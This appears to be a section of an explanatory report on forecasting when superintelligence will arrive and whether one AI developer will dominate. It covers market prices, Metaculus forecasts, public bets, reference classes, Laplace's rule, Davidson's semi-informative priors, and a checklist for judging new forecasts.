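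It is also hard to tell from prices whether investors expect a monopoly or an oligopoly when nobody knows who will win. Suppose AI will bring its developers profits worth $4 trillion today. If investors expect two companies to share them equally, each company is worth $2 trillion. If they expect one of the two to take everything but think each is equally likely to win, each is still worth $2 trillion, because it has a 50% chance of $4 trillion. The roughly equal valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic are compatible with both expectations. If good news for one company regularly lowered the value of the other, that would be better evidence that investors expect a monopoly.

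The fall in AI shares late in 2026 shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about monopoly from prices. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it almost 12% below its record of 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD fell 17%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, and also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The market was still weak a month later, when the Nasdaq 100 fell another 2.6% in a day, according to the last closing prices in Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

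Shares in chip makers and data centre companies fell together, so investors seem to have been reacting to news about how much AI infrastructure would be built and how profitable it would be, more than about which AI developer would win. A halt to construction could help the leading AI developers by keeping newcomers from getting computing power, so share prices could fall across the industry while the chance of a monopoly rose.

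### Metaculus's date for general AI

Metaculus gives an explicit date for when a single "general" AI system will be publicly known to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. More than 1,900 people have taken part in the forecast. The robotic requirement makes this standard harder to meet than AGI in the usual sense, which covers only cognitive work.

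The crowd's median date moved from around 2040 in late 2022 to around 2031 in late 2024, so the speed of progress had clearly surprised the crowd. By July 2026 the median had moved only slightly further, to November 2030, which suggests that progress since late 2024 has been close to what the crowd expected.

A second Metaculus question is whether AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040. Andrews and Farboodi report that the forecast probability rose steeply in the first half of 2022 and again after the release of ChatGPT, and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023. Experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap. The crowd's steady forecast shows that its members are confident, but their accuracy on this question is still unknown.

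### Public bets

The few settled bets provide evidence about accuracy. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and others a total of £1,250 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978. He lost a match to the program Deep Thought in 1989, more than a decade later than McCarthy's side had predicted.

More recent bets have gone the other way. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an AI model would correctly draw complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. The model had to get at least three of five scenes right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander claimed victory after about three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed whether the pictures counted, and won in 2025 with a later model.

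Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI succeeded, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 2 to 1, though he too had thought the result unlikely. His Brier score, where 0 is perfect, is 0.71 if he meant 16%, compared with 0.85 for Christiano.

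Bets on extinction need unusual terms because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed money for 13 years at a real interest rate of about 5.5%. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, people who expect the world to end should be willing to borrow this way.

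## From the record to a probability

Neither market prices nor the few settled bets give a usable probability that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. A reader who wants one can start from a base rate, meaning how often similar forecasts came true or similar events happened, and adjust it for newer evidence. The hard part is deciding which past cases are similar, and that choice can change the answer more than tenfold.

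### Which past cases to count

The set of cases behind a base rate is its reference class. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 fits into at least four:

| Reference class | Record | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confident forecasts of superintelligence within about five years | No hits | Few cases, and many repeat one another |
| All forecasts of AI milestones | Mixed, with recent benchmark forecasts mostly too cautious | Most milestones are much easier than superintelligence |
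| Claims that technology will soon transform or destroy society | Mostly misses in published lists | Writers choose the failures |
| Accelerations of world economic growth | About two in 10,000 years | Too few cases, and technology now changes much faster |

Confident forecasts with short deadlines are the closest match, but nobody seems to have compiled a complete list of them. A broader class that includes every AI milestone contains many successes. For example, about half of the State of AI Report's one-year predictions came true. But passing a benchmark is much easier than beating the best people at nearly everything, so the success rate for this class is probably too high for superintelligence.

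Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects many of the failed predictions that have given claims of imminent upheaval a poor reputation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing from the air. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Neither prediction came true. But a list of failures can't show how often such predictions come true, and Palladium accepts that each one needs judging on its own reasoning. Baldwin was right that bombers would destroy cities but overestimated what that would do to civilisation, so his mistake is better evidence about forecasts of AI's effects than about forecasts of its arrival.

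Economic history gives a base rate that doesn't rely on anyone's predictions. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that AI will transform the world by 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

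Even when people agree on which two events count, they can get very different rates. If farming and industry are the only two transformations in about 10,000 years, and each year is equally likely to bring another, the chance of one in any five years is about 0.1%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumed instead that the chance in each year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress is much faster now, his upper limit for a modern year is about 1 in 130, or roughly 4% over five years, which is almost forty times as high.

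In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a similar spread when he estimated how often a major invention transforms the world. His estimate is about 1% if he counts every invention on a historical timeline. It rises to about 18% if he groups similar inventions together and counts only those that might have looked transformative in advance. Both figures depend on his judgement of which inventions looked important and which turned out to be.

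Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past extinctions, industrial revolutions and accidents are no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI, so any probability based on them is a guess.

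That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but refusing to choose a reference class doesn't remove the problem. Someone who dismisses a forecast because "people always say that" is already using past forecasts as a reference class. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly about the history of technology and less about the AI systems themselves. If they are right, better data on AI will not settle which reference class is right.

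### Laplace's rule

Suppose a reader collects 20 expired forecasts of superintelligence, and all of them failed. The observed success rate is zero, but 20 cases are too few to justify giving the next forecast no chance at all. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record:

probability that the next forecast comes true = (hits + 1) / (forecasts + 2)

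If none of 20 forecasts came true, the estimated probability that the next one will is 1/22, or about 5%. This estimate comes from assuming, before looking at the record, that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and AI forecasts often aren't. Muehlhauser traced most of the dated predictions in the historical dataset to three sources. If the 20 forecasters copied their dates from one another, or all extended the same trend, their failures count as fewer than 20 independent ones. If they count as five, the next forecast has a 1/7 chance of being right, or about 14%.

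Discovering that some of the failed forecasts were copies of others makes the next forecast more credible, because the reader has less evidence against it. But if the new forecast relies on the same reasoning as the old ones, 14% is too high, because that reasoning has already failed.

Copying also makes agreement among pending forecasts weaker evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, treats the recent shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. But the people behind these methods read one another's work and saw the same new AI models, so their agreement counts for less than it would if the three methods were independent.

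Laplace's rule also starts high, giving a probability of 1/2 when there is no record at all. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* notes that it would have given the first American president a 50% chance of resigning. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that for events without precedent, such as nuclear war or AGI, the rule nearly always gives too high a probability, because it ignores what people knew before they started counting. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a hit and half a miss. It lowers the 5% to about 2% and the 14% to about 8%.

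### Adding evidence and a second claim

The forecasting record is only a starting point. Suppose the reader then learns that AI is speeding up AI research, and thinks there was a 50% chance of seeing this by now if the forecast is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The evidence is five times as likely if the forecast is true, so the reader multiplies the odds by five. Odds of 1 to 21 become 5 to 21, or a probability of 19%. Odds of 1 to 6 become 5 to 6, or 45%.

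The last column of the table multiplies the result by an assumed 20% chance of a single winner if superintelligence arrives:

| Starting assumptions | Base rate | After the evidence | With a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent failures, Laplace | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| 5 independent failures, Laplace | 14% | 45% | 9% |
| 20 independent failures, Jeffreys | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 independent failures, Jeffreys | 8% | 31% | 6% |

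Every input here is illustrative, not an estimate: the 20 forecasts, the reduction to five, the factor of five and the 20%. The results are no more reliable than these inputs.

The strength of the new evidence matters at least as much as the base rate. With Laplace's rule, the probabilities would be 9% and 25%, instead of 19% and 45%, if the evidence were only twice as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false. If the evidence were 20 times as likely, they would be 49% and 77%. Two people who agree about the history of AI forecasting can therefore reach very different probabilities because they interpret METR's results differently.

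A reader can also easily count the same evidence several times. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve. Multiplying the odds by five for each one multiplies them by 125 in total, which wrongly treats the three as independent.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too low. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to 95%, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. Each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. The 20% in the table is therefore the chance of a single winner once superintelligence exists, which may be very different from the chance today.

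### Events that happen only once

The main objection to this method is that superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once. Every forecast with an earlier deadline must fail, so the record will contain only failures until the day it arrives. For example, every forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match by some date before 1997 failed, including any for 1996, the year before Deep Blue won.

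If superintelligence arrives in either 2028 or 2128, the chance that every forecast for 2026 or earlier fails is 100%. The likelihood ratio between the two dates is therefore 1, so the failures can't help a reader choose between them.

The number of failures also depends on how many people make forecasts. If another 80 people had predicted superintelligence by 2025, Laplace's rule would give the next forecast a probability of 1/102 instead of 1/22, although nothing about AI would be different. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader argued that more people should care about AI timing as AGI gets closer, so seeing many such people is a reason to expect AGI soon. But interest in a technology can grow and then fade, as it did after the AI boom of the 1980s.

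Old failed forecasts reveal little about when superintelligence will arrive, but they do count against the forecasters' methods and confidence. Someone who was 90% sure of a date that then passed was badly overconfident, even if the prediction comes true a year later. The supercomputers Hans Moravec predicted arrived without human-level AI, which was evidence against assuming that computing power is enough to produce it.

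After several such misses, a reader should give less weight to the next confident date from the same person or method. In the extreme case, the forecast shouldn't change the reader's view at all, but it doesn't become evidence that superintelligence is far away. Applying Laplace's rule to a list of forecasts mixes up how reliable the forecasters are with how far away superintelligence is. The rule works better as a rough measure of how much to trust the forecasters.

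### Counting effort instead of forecasts

Tom Davidson avoided part of this problem by counting attempts to build AGI rather than predictions of it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who knew only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had built AGI.

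If each year is one trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time, and counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, by Sevilla and Erdil, proposes a correction for this dependence on the unit.

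Davidson fixed both problems by choosing a more sensible chance of success for the first trial. He looked at how long ambitious scientific fields took to reach their goals (a median of 75 years in 11 successful cases), how often technologies had transformed society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures had stayed open. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak, but used them to estimate a chance of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first year, with 1/300 as his best guess.

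If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the chance in the next year after n years without success is 1/(N + n). With a first-year chance of 1/300, the 64 years without success by 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. The drop is small because early success was already considered unlikely. Over the 16 years to 2036, the yearly chances add up to about 4%.

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, however, because far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial:

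| One trial | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in all the researcher-years spent on AI so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run so far | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave the three versions equal weight and put another 10% on AGI being impossible. The combined probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He called these results "semi-informative priors" because they use some evidence but leave out how capable AI has become.

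The method assumes that AGI will result from repeated trials with a constant chance of success. That is certainly false, and one reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the method, called the method "useless" because of it. But the assumption may matter less than it seems. Davidson also simulated projects that had to complete several steps in order. Their early chances of success were much lower, but after about 50 years the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other. The simulation did not assume how many steps were left, so there could be just one.

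Davidson's 2021 calculation is now out of date. Six of the 16 years have passed without AGI, which by itself lowers the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from about 4% to 2.6%, and gives only about 1% by the end of 2030. The inputs for computing power are even more out of date. The largest training run in the calculation was GPT-3's, at about $4.6 million, and the cautious assumption was that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million. GPT-4 passed that in 2023, and GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion. Many of the trials Davidson expected by 2036 have therefore already taken place and count as failures, but spending is also on course to produce many more trials than his cautious case allowed.

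His figure for growth in research, 11% a year, came from counts of published papers. Anthropic reports that Claude now leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, so it is no longer clear what counts as a researcher-year.

The most important omission is AI's current abilities. In 2021 Davidson thought leaving them out made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by late 2026 it probably makes them too low. Evidence that is five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would raise his 8% probability of AGI by then to about 30%. Forecasters who consider such evidence give even higher probabilities. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the central estimates of AGI's arrival from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s.

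The 8% is therefore out of date as a forecast, but the argument behind it still holds. Someone who doesn't look at AI itself can put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they think that, as of 1956, AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Judging a new forecast

These steps work for a forecast of superintelligence, of monopoly or of both:

1. Find the definition. If there is none, write down the weakest and strongest reasonable readings and judge them separately.

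2. Find the deadline, and check whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down.

3. Find the probability. If there is only a median date, read it as a 50% chance by then.

4. Look up the forecaster's full record, not the famous hits or misses, and compare it with what a simple trend line would have predicted. A good record on ordinary questions is weak support for very small probabilities. In a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, one forecaster is perfect and another is identical except for never going below 1%. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

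5. Ask what the forecaster gains if people believe the forecast. The one- or two-decade correction that AI Impacts suggests for published dates comes from forecasts that looked decades ahead, so it is no use for a three-year deadline. It is better to give more weight to specific claims that outsiders can check.

6. Look for evidence that doesn't come from the forecaster, count related measures once, and decide in advance what would change your mind. RAND suggests rethinking long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In autumn 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a week.

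7. Split a combined claim into steps, and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. A forecast that one *named* company will dominate after superintelligence has three: superintelligence by the deadline, a single winner if it arrives, and this company as the winner. With illustrative chances of 19%, 20% and 40%, the whole forecast gets about 1.5%.
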